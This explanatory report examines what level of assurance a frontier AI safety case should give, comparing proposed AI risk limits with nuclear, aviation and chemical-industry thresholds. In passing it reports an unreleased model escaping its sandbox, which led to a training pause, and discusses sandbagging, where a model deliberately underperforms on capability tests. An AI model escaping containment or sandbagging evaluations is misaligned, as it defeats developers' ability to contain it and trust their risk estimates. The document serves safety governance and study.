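# How Much Assurance a Frontier AI Safety Case Should Provide

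## What a safety case claims and what "enough assurance" means

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal start to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted it. Aviation, railways and petrochemicals followed. Before adopting safety cases, firms in several of these industries had shown safety mainly by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a firm could follow every rule without working out how its own plant might kill people. Under the newer approach, the firm must work that out and argue in writing that its system is acceptably safe. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them.

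Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to apply the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI went some way towards adopting it in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the scores it earns shape its later behaviour.) The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it will be to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. Even if a developer does write one, someone must still decide how strong the argument has to be before anyone acts on it.

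### The parts of the argument

A safety case argues for a top claim, such as "this system does not pose unacceptable risk". This claim is about an outcome, so a list of tests run or standards followed cannot replace it. Sub-claims support the top claim and, if all true, should together establish it. Evidence supports the sub-claims. The safety case also describes the system, its setting and the assumptions the argument depends on.

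*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for a hypothetical trillion-parameter model. Anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk in that setting, because it could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried. The sub-claims list the dangerous abilities it would need and state that it lacks each one. For evidence, the paper proposes expert consultation on where the danger thresholds lie, test results with the scripts that produced them, a report from outside testers who tried to break the system, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to the model's abilities. The case assumes that those improvements will not exceed a year of better prompting and surrounding software, plus a set amount of further training.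 Past that point, the developer must write a new case.

A reviewer of such a document has to check whether the evidence supports each sub-claim and whether the sub-claims together establish the top claim. The evidence may fail to support a sub-claim because, say, the tests were too easy. Even if every sub-claim is true, the top claim may be false because the list of dangerous abilities left one out. This second fault is harder to see because the reviewer has to notice something the document doesn't mention.

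Buhl and colleagues expect this "inability" argument to stop working as models improve. They list three other arguments a developer could make, which are that safeguards would stop the model from doing harm (control), that the model reliably does no harm although it could (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have assessed it as safe (deference). A developer that has paused because of what its model did or can do can probably no longer use the inability argument and has to rely on one of these less tested arguments.

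In a safety case, the setting deserves as much attention as the model. Bloomfield and Rushby, two engineers with long experience of safety-critical software, point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software on its own. Hazards lie in the surroundings, so a program is safe or unsafe only as part of a particular aircraft doing a particular job. For an AI training run, the equivalent of the aircraft would include the sandbox (the sealed computing environment in which the model runs), the monitoring, the network connections and the staff who respond to alarms.

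### Who writes, who checks and who decides

Usually, the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and someone with authority, such as a board or a regulator, makes the decision. Sometimes one body both reviews the case and makes the decision. Under OpenAI's guidelines, all three steps can happen within the company. 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) reported for a Chinese financial news site, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), that a second team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case, the training team answers it, and the case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run.

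Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that AI tools can now produce a coherent-looking safety case that no human has thought through. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, they propose that the decision-maker accept or reject the top claim in a written "sentencing statement" and answer for it afterwards. They also ask for a register of whatever the decision-maker does not understand. For each entry, the decision-maker judges how well they understand it and whether their decision depends on understanding it. If it does, they must close the gap, give reasons for trusting someone else's understanding, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide. The researchers worked out the method on paper for a fictional robotics company, but they have not yet checked whether their tests would catch a decision-maker who doesn't understand the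 case.

### Three questions inside "safe enough"

People who argue over whether a system is safe enough are often arguing about different things. One may be asking how much risk is tolerable. Another may accept the limit but doubt that the risk is below it. A third may agree with both the limit and the risk estimate but object that the company had no right to accept the risk on everyone else's behalf.

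Bloomfield and Rushby argue that an assurance case, their broader term for a safety case, should deliver two judgments, one of how safe the system is and one of how confident we can be in that assessment. They illustrate the first with a probability of critical failure below one in a billion per hour, and the second with a statement such as "95% confident", which they read as an expectation of being wrong one time in twenty. A lower risk estimate isn't necessarily more reassuring, because the argument for it may be weaker. A developer might have an excellent argument that the risk is about 1 in 1,000 but only a flimsy one that it is 1 in a million.

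Some arithmetic shows how much the second judgment matters. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the annual risk is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that if its argument is wrong, the true risk is 1 in 100. A decision-maker who takes both possibilities into account faces an overall risk of

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595,

or about 1 in 1,700, roughly six times the stated limit. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% chance that the argument fails. The 1 in 100 is invented, and a milder fallback would give a milder result, but a case that reports only the first number leaves the reader unable to do the sum at all.

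How much confidence to demand depends on the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether it could then be reversed. They also think that the methods now common for AI, such as random testing and hiring attackers to try to make a model misbehave, provide very low confidence. If they are right, a frontier safety case will more often fall short because confidence in its risk estimate is too low than because the estimated risk is too high.

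Neither judgment settles who may accept the remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby call the tolerability of risk a social and political issue that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. Societies are inconsistent about which risks they tolerate. People accept deaths on the road that they would not accept in air travel, and the tolerable rate of deaths caused by self-driving cars has been put at a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. A developer cannot learn from testing how much risk the public will tolerate from its training runs.

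### What "below 1 in 10,000 a year" leaves open

A hypothetical developer has paused training and wants to resume. It claims in its safety case that resuming carries less than a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe. The figure is also hypothetical, but regulators of other hazardous industries use limits of this general form. Even with an exact figure, the claim means very little until the developer specifies the harm, the period, the system and the level of confidence.

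The harm makes the largest difference. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, gives one legal definition of catastrophic risk (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm from information that is already public in similar form.

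Other definitions of catastrophe set much higher thresholds. The table applies the same 1 in 10,000 chance to four of them and gives the average deaths per year if the catastrophe were just large enough to qualify.

| What counts as a catastrophe | Smallest qualifying death toll | Average deaths a year at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 51 (or injuries or property damage instead) | 0.005 |
| Sample safety objective in Buhl and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.1 |
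| General description of catastrophic risk in Buhl and colleagues | tens of thousands (or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or major social and political disruption) | 1 or more |
| Human extinction | about 8 billion | about 800,000 |

The stakes grow about 160 million times from the first row to the last, while the wording of the claim stays the same. Even the last figure counts only people now alive, and extinction also rules out any recovery or second attempt. A risk that a city might accept from a chemical plant could be outrageous if the harm is human extinction. Buhl and colleagues paired their 1,000 deaths with a limit of 1 in 10 million a year, a thousand times stricter than the developer's figure, but they offered it only as an example of the format.

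The Californian definition also restricts more than the number of deaths. It covers only "foreseeable" risks, so a developer working to it could leave out any way of causing harm that nobody has thought of. The harm must also come from a single incident, which excludes damage that builds up across millions of small events. The definition gives no probability to compare with the 1 in 10,000, and the act has large developers describe their own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities.

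A risk limit also needs a stated period. An annual risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. If the limit applies to each decision instead, a developer that restarts ten training runs in a year, each at a risk of 1 in 10,000, reaches about 1 in 1,000 in that year. The developer must also say whether it counts harm when the harm happens or when its cause arises. If someone steals a model during training and uses it in an attack eighteen months later, a claim about "this year" might or might not include the attack.

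The system could be one training run, one model through its whole life, or everything the company operates. A narrow boundary makes a low risk estimate easier to reach. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that drawing the boundary too tightly, around the algorithm alone, is a known cause of failure in complex systems. They add that even routine parts of the service, such as how updates are released, count toward the total risk allowed.

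With all four fixed, the developer might claim to be 95% confident that, in the twelve months after the restart, reinforcement learning on this model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off an event that kills 1,000 or more people, whenever the deaths occur. The claim would cover only training in this sandbox, with no outside network access and with staff watching the monitors. This version is clumsier than the original, but a reviewer can now ask whether the sandbox really has no outside access, why the threshold is 1,000 deaths, and where the 95% came from.

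### Resuming training, internal use and release

That version of the claim covers training only. A developer must make at least two more decisions about the same model, which are whether its own staff may use it and whether to offer it to outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) assigns different safeguards to each stage. For research, it emphasises containing models in sandboxes. For internal deployment, it emphasises testing alignment (whether the model pursues what its developers intend) and monitoring the model's behaviour closely. For external deployment, it focuses on misuse and misalignment at scale.

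The standard may also have to differ because the evidence does. Testers can examine a model before a developer decides to release it, but when the developer decides whether to resume training, the finished model doesn't exist yet and its abilities can only be forecast. A case for resuming therefore has to rely heavily on containment and rules for stopping, and less on tests of the finished model's abilities. If the containment holds, though, training exposes fewer people than release does, and the developer can halt the run at any time. Internal use falls between the two. No anonymous customers can misuse the model, but staff may give it access to the company's code and computers, which a sandbox would block.

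Existing rules cover the decision to train a model least. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and requires a public report when a developer does so. Large developers must also explain how they review risks before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, and must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. The act does not require such a review before starting or resuming a training run, although its definition of catastrophic risk covers development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applied its risk process to externally deployed models and only in some cases to internal use.

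Feakins and colleagues find the same imbalance in research on AI safety cases, most of which focuses on whether a finished model is safe to release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that not crashing in tests is only one part of the argument for its safety. They also object to writing separate cases for separate stages, since choices made early in training affect what can go wrong later. This is a fair warning against three unconnected documents, but one continuous case can still be held to three standards. It can support a decision to resume training and still fall short of what release would require.

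### Why a pause forces the question

A voluntary pause is a halt in training or use that a developer imposes on itself and can end on its own. Heath (2026) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in the summer of 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI had restarted training by late October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026).

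In ordinary development, a company can go for years without saying how much assurance is enough, because work continues unless somebody objects, even if the safety case is unfinished. During a pause, work restarts only when someone with authority says the case is sufficient. That person is applying some standard, whether or not anyone has written it down. The developer loses money, and perhaps its lead, with every week of delay, so the people who judge the case have reasons to find it convincing. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance even without such pressure. In a voluntary pause, no outside body has to agree before work resumes, so the same company can write the case, choose the standard and declare that the case has met it.

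## Numerical limits on catastrophic risk

The paused developer's figure of 1 in 10,000 follows the format of the limits that regulators set for aircraft, reactors and chemical plants. Those limits have different units and purposes, so anyone applying one to AI has to check what it originally measured.

### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and dams

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour. The limits are looser for less severe failures. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that compiles safety limits from many industries, a fault that slightly increases the crew's workload may have a probability as high as 1 in 1,000 per flight-hour, while one that seriously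 injures or kills a few passengers must stay below 1 in 10 million.

The aviation limit looks stricter as an hourly figure than it would as an annual one. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year exactly at the limit of one in a billion per hour has about a 1 in 330,000 chance of such a failure in that year. For a fleet of 1,000 such airliners, the annual chance is about 1 in 330.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets an upper and a lower level of annual risk for each kind of harm. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, puts the levels for any one person's risk of dying from an accident at the site at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, whether at once or years later, the levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million.

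ONR calls risk above the upper level unacceptable and may shut the plant down. But an old plant can keep running above that level if its operator shows that there is no reasonably practicable way to cut the risk further in the short term, and has a plan to reduce it later. Below the lower level, inspectors stop looking for improvements, provided the risk estimate is credible. The framework has no legal status. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) proposes to rename its "numerical targets" as "risk indicators", to make clear that inspectors use the figures to decide where to focus. ONR plans to publish the final version by the end of 2026 and to update the framework once a government panel has reported on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

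American reactor criteria are defined in terms of damage to the plant. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives the figures as 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to the reactor core and 1 in 100,000 for a large release of radioactivity. They are based on a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission policy that a plant should add less than 0.1% to people's background risk of early death or cancer. Analysts converted that percentage into absolute figures using American data from the 1980s, and nobody has updated the baseline since. According to Koessler and colleagues, the commission uses its safety goals mainly to judge whether the whole industry needs new requirements, and rarely to pass or fail a particular reactor.

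For dams, the US Bureau of Reclamation plots the probability of a failure against the number of people it would kill. Where the guideline has a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, a dam that would kill twice as many people is allowed to fail only half as often, which keeps the average number of deaths per year constant. The aviation and reactor limits do not adjust for the number of people killed, and for AI this adjustment matters more than anything else.

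### One person's risk and many people's risk

ONR took its two levels for individual risk from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published in 2001. HSE regards a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for workers. For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. Below 1 in a million a year, HSE considers the risk broadly acceptable for everyone. These limits are based on the idea that each person has a right to a certain level of protection, whatever other people gain from the activity. In June 2025, HSE confirmed that it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

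HSE admits that its limits on individual risk "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In the late 1990s, for example, a person in Britain had about a 1 in 1.5 million chance each year of dying in a gas accident. Public concern about accidents that kill many people at once usually constrains a company before these limits do.

An individual risk limit does not account for how many people share the risk. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in a million annual chance of an explosion that would kill all 100,000 people living nearby. Each neighbour's annual risk of death is 1 in a million, which is broadly acceptable. Each would face the same risk if the plant instead killed one neighbour at random every ten years, even though the explosion would kill them all at once.

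Regulators therefore add a limit on societal risk, meaning the risk of many deaths in a single event. They usually use an F-N curve, which plots F, the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, against N. The limit is a line that slopes downwards, so the more people an accident would kill, the rarer it has to be.

HSE fixed one point on such a line. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people would happen more than once in 5,000 years. This criterion comes from a decision about the installations on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE applies the criterion directly only to major industrial installations, and warns that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports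 stadium.

To extend the criterion to other death tolls, a regulator has to choose a slope. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document for inspectors of major chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, assumes a slope of −1, as on the dam chart. Since 50 deaths × 1/5,000 per year = 0.01, the limit becomes

F(N) = 0.01 / N per year.

An accident that kills at least 1,000 people is then allowed at most once in 100,000 years. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which other regulators' acceptable frequency for 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the country and industry. The UK's criteria for transporting dangerous substances are at the lenient end, with 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and 1 in a million acceptable. Switzerland's criteria for fixed installations and tunnels are at the strict end and treat even 1 in a billion as unacceptable.

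These limits already apply to the kind of event the paused developer might mean. The more precise version of the developer's claim was that the annual chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people is less than 1 in 10,000. ONR's upper level for events that kill 100 or more people, which include these, is 1 in 100,000 a year. A nuclear site with only the developer's level of assurance might therefore have a risk ten times the level ONR calls unacceptable. HSE's line gives the same factor of ten. The developer would narrowly meet the British transport criteria, but its risk could be 100,000 times what the Swiss criteria allow.

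Regulators can also be stricter about a risk that has not yet begun. HSE generally advises against new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the limit for the general public. It explains that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little compared with making an existing site safer. A paused training run resembles the unbuilt houses because nobody faces its risk until someone approves the run. The developer would reply that a long pause costs it far more than a builder loses on one rejected estate.

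### Extending the limits to extinction

None of these regulators had human extinction in mind, but their limits are the obvious starting point for an extinction limit. They could be extended in two ways.

One approach is to use the individual limit. If an event would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it is the same as the chance that it happens, so HSE's limits for the public apply directly. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. The developer's figure is at the very top of the tolerable range between these limits.

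The alternative is to follow the societal line down to 8 billion deaths:

F = 0.01 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000000000125 per year.

That is 1 in 800 billion, which is 80 million times stricter than the upper individual limit and 800,000 times stricter than the lower one. The table compares the developer's 1 in 10,000 with this line at four death tolls.

| People killed | Highest tolerable annual frequency on HSE's extended line | The developer's 1 in 10,000 |
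|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | half the limit |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times the limit |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in a million | 100 times the limit |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 80 million times the limit |

If a plant's worst accident would kill exactly 100 neighbours, the individual limit and the societal line both allow it once in 10,000 years. For larger accidents, the two methods diverge in proportion to the death toll. The individual limit holds each person's risk constant, so expected deaths grow with the number of people exposed, reaching 800,000 a year for a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of extinction. The societal line holds the expected deaths from an accident of each size constant, at an average of one a century even for extinction, so each person's permitted risk shrinks as more people are exposed.

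Anyone who applies the individual limit to extinction assumes that it does not matter how many others die at the same time. That is reasonable for a neighbour deciding whether to move house, but for extinction it ignores the loss of any chance to recover and the effect on future generations, to which HSE itself gives extra weight.

The societal figure instead relies on extending a straight line from one judgment about Canvey Island to a death toll 160 million times larger, although HSE doubts that the criterion works even for dams. It also allows a technology that might benefit billions of people the same number of expected deaths as one industrial complex on the Thames. Koessler and colleagues point out that greater benefits can justify looser limits, but that AI's benefits are extremely hard to estimate, partly because a company's revenue doesn't reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

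The slope is also disputable. A slope of −1 counts every death equally. Someone who thinks one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each would want a steeper line, which would lower the limit for extinction even further. HSE's inspectors once used a measure that gave large accidents this extra weight, but the COMAH guidance switched to expected deaths because research had questioned the practice.

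One could also reject numerical limits altogether. HSE believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable because their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". On that view, no annual probability could make a risk of extinction tolerable, but the same reasoning would make it hard to permit anything with even a remote chance of causing extinction.

The individual limit is more useful than the 1 in 10¹² figure, which is not a finding about what society tolerates, because the individual limit works as a ceiling. A looser limit on extinction risk would expose every person on Earth to more risk than Britain lets a factory impose on its closest neighbour. The case for a limit far below that ceiling is strong, but these two calculations cannot determine how far below it should be.

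### What researchers have proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has offered a figure between the two. In a press interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he started from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown of 1 in 10 million a year. Because extinction is worse, he put its acceptable chance at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. By that standard, the risk in the developer's claim would be 10,000 to 100,000 times too high.

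Russell's argument depends heavily on which nuclear criterion it starts from. A limit of 1 in 10 million matches the French and Russian criteria for a large release of radioactivity, but the American criterion for core damage is a thousand times looser, at 1 in 10,000. Applying Russell's requirement that extinction be 10 to 100 times less likely to the American figure would give a limit of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. The factor of 10 to 100 is also much smaller than the difference in deaths would suggest. Russell's result is better understood as an expert's judgment that uses the nuclear figure as a reference point than as a calculation.

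Russell wants the number to determine whether anyone may build the system at all. He concluded in the interview that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times "too dangerous to allow", which implies a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. According to NDTV, he has also urged governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives no figure for the tolerable risk of extinction but argues that it should be considerably lower than that of a skyscraper collapsing. The European standard it cites puts the acceptable failure rate for buildings such as grandstands and concert halls at about 1 in 10 million a year. The author is wary of making such a number the test for AI companies, because they might respond with "fake low probabilities" and clever experiments to back them up.

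In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer want the companies to publish their own numbers. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They reviewed the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none stated how much residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, the company would accept. They ask each company to estimate the total risk from its approach, including dangers not yet identified, and to halt if that total exceeds the expected benefits.

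Koessler and colleagues recommend a more modest use of numerical limits. A company would first set a risk threshold, which limits how likely a given harm may be, and then use it to choose a capability threshold, the level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. Capability thresholds are easier to apply because a company can test what a model can do, but a company that picks one by intuition cannot know how much risk it is accepting.

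Suppose a company decides that the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 or more people with its AI model's help must stay below 1 in 100,000 a year. It builds a risk model, which traces the path from the AI model's abilities to the deaths. If the company expects ten groups a year to attempt such an attack, each attempt may have at most about a 1 in a million chance of succeeding because of the AI model. Experts estimate how much help the AI model would have to give to push the chance above that limit. That amount of help becomes the capability threshold, and the company uses the same risk model to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down. It can then test each new AI model for that level of help instead of estimating the risk from scratch.

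Koessler and colleagues would also use the risk threshold directly in decisions to train or release a model, but only as one consideration among several. If the estimated risk exceeded the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have a veto, or run more tests. They think risk estimates are still too unreliable for the threshold to settle the decision by itself, but would give it more weight as the estimates improve. They propose no figure and consider regulators the most legitimate people to choose one.

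A related idea is to divide risk into tiers. In many industries, a regulator sets two numerical risk thresholds. Above the higher one, the activity may not proceed. Between the two, it may proceed if the company takes further measures. Below the lower one, no further measures are needed. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe recent proposals that use quantitative tiers and models of specific accident scenarios to justify capability thresholds better. They find that most AI companies' thresholds still show only that harm is possible. Such thresholds often neglect how likely the harm is, which depends on outside factors such as who might misuse the model. As a result, a company can't easily justify the strength of its safeguards.

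The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, takes a position close to that of Koessler and colleagues. Its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm, but regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise for now because risk is so difficult to estimate.

Russell would compare the paused developer's figure of 1 in 10,000 with a limit set by government and refuse permission. Koessler and colleagues would instead ask which model abilities the developer assumed in reaching that figure, and at what level of ability the run would have to stop again. The developer could answer both questions in a form a reviewer can test.

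### How separate limits add up

A limit that looks small for one company can allow a considerable risk overall. Suppose five developers each run a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe for ten years. That makes 50 developer-years. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5%. If the catastrophe is extinction, a 1 in 200 chance amounts to 40 million deaths on average. The risks may not be independent, since the developers use similar methods and could all make the same mistake. That can only lower the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the five always failed together, the ten-year figure would be about 0.1%.

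This problem is less acute for chemical plants because they mostly endanger different people. Frontier developers all expose the same 8 billion people to the risk of extinction, so the limit on risk to an individual has to cover all developers combined. If five developers each run a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, every person faces a risk of about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times HSE's ceiling. To stay within the ceiling, each developer would have to keep its annual risk below 1 in 50,000. To hold the total for the whole decade to 1 in 10,000, each would have to keep its annual risk to about 1 in 500,000.

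A company can also increase the total risk it is allowed by dividing the risk into parts and applying the full limit to each. US regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators later merged these into a single limit of 1 in 10,000, close to the sum of the three. An AI developer that applied 1 in 10,000 separately to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would allow itself three times its stated limit. HSE prevents one version of this by treating all the chemical units that one company controls on a site as a single activity.

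Averaging risk over a year can also make it look lower. A three-week training run might carry the whole year's 1 in 10,000 risk, which is a rate of about 1 in 580 a year while the run lasts. ONR's draft principles allow for the short periods of higher risk that a plant may need, but under them, inspectors should not accept a justification that relies only on the short duration or on averaging the risk over a longer period. The operator must also show that it has suitable controls in place during the period of higher risk and can reverse course or recover control if something goes wrong.

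### Why set a number at all

A developer that avoids setting a limit because people disagree about the right figure still accepts some level of risk each time it trains or releases a model, and nobody outside the company can see what that level is. Setting a limit requires deciding how heavily to weigh deaths against benefits, how much future generations count, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues think the debate should begin early because these choices are difficult. Because ministers made their judgment on Canvey Island explicit, they had to defend it and critics could challenge it.

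Numerical estimates also let a company compare dangers. It tests a model's hacking ability and its knowledge of pathogens in different ways, so it can't tell from the test scores whether its capability threshold for hacking allows more risk than its threshold for pathogens. Once it expresses both risks as expected deaths, it may discover that it has spent most of its safety budget on the smaller one. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would provide this benefit, but a limit also obliges the company to act on the estimate.

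During a pause, the main advantage of a limit is that it can be fixed in advance. A company that estimates the risk first and then asks whether the result is acceptable has a strong incentive to say yes. If it has already published a limit, it must either meet it or change it publicly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures can become ad hoc. This protection depends on when the limit was published. If the paused developer first mentioned 1 in 10,000 in its case for resuming, it may have chosen that figure because it thought it could meet it.

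A company that can't change the 1 in 10,000 limit may be tempted to adjust its assumptions to lower its risk estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest dividing the work so that, for a biological attack, separate assessors estimate how much the model helps with coming up with the idea, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. No single assessor would then control the final number, though whoever combines the estimates still could.

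A limit expresses how much risk people are willing to bear, so a regulator can set one without a record of AI disasters. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators set limits by looking at the risks people already accept, by weighing costs against benefits or, most often, by copying another industry. Nobody had thousands of years of accident data from Canvey Island either. The most common objection is that industrial limits rest on long records of failure, which AI lacks. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point about aviation, where regulators have data on accidents and understand how aircraft fail. But the lack of such records affects the estimate that a company compares with the limit, not the limit itself.

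The objection is much stronger when applied to the estimate. Engineers at a chemical plant can look up how often valves stick and tanks leak, but a developer has no comparable records for a model that tries to escape its sandbox. A separate problem is whether anyone could demonstrate a risk as low as 1 in a million, let alone 1 in a billion. Collman and colleagues argue that sound engineering requires a number even when it is a guess, because others can then criticise it and the company can revise it as it learns more.

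Even a rough estimate can show that a risk is too high. In the article with Russell's interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put it at 10%. These figures cover AI as a whole, with no stated period, so they don't measure the risk of any one training run. But a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would take more than a thousand years to add up to even 10%.

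## What evidence can show about very small probabilities

With no AI catastrophes to count, the paused developer must estimate risk from expert judgment and from evidence about smaller events, such as test results and ordinary cyberattacks.

### Building an estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six stages for building the kind of risk model that Koessler and colleagues recommend, with cyberattacks as the test case.

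The researchers begin by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. Standard lists of these give 560 combinations for cyberattacks, so the researchers drop implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target. They then list what determines the annual damage in each remaining scenario: how many groups would try, how often, the chance of success at every step, and the damage from a successful attack. In the third stage, they estimate these values for a world without AI, mostly from crime statistics and past cases.

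The next two stages add AI. The researchers pick a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, whose scores should reflect how much an AI model could help an attacker. They then ask experts what the scores imply for the attack. For example, how likely would a criminal group be to develop a certain type of malware if a given coding task were the hardest that its AI model could solve? Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and may revise them. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

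In the last stage, a computer picks a random value for each input from the experts' ranges, calculates the annual damage and repeats this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of outcomes with a probability for each.

Multiplying the estimated probabilities of an attack's steps can produce a very uncertain result. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the product could be wrong by a factor of about 12. If the errors share a cause and all go in the same direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 3⁵ = 243.

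Murray and colleagues identify one likely common cause of error. Tests may underestimate a model's abilities because the testers did not try hard enough to bring them out, or because the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Every estimate based on those tests would then be too low. The researchers expect that the chance of this would matter more than any other input if they included it in their calculations. They also warn that their method probably underestimates risks in which rare, extreme events cause most of the harm. For simplicity, they gave no probability to routes they had not modelled, and they give no figure for total risk.

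Experts' probability estimates are hard to check when the event has never happened. In one small experiment, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that the expert read them critically, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends relying on experts on the grounds that some AI risks, such as losing control of a model, have no precedent. It also points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert estimates for reactors, although those experts have equipment records.

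### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, carried a calculation of this kind through to a figure in dollars. For each type of attack, they calculate the expected annual harm as

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. To find how much harm AI adds, they subtract the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it, and add up the differences across all types of attack.

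The researchers start from a published estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines surveys of British businesses and American individuals with data on security spending. The researchers treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimate how much harm Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, would add if anyone could use it. The table gives their inputs for ransomware attacks on large companies and one input they use to compare forms of access.

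| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year without AI | 50,000 | Assumed, so that all ten types add up to $500 billion |
| Harm per successful attack | $4 million | Assumed in the same way |
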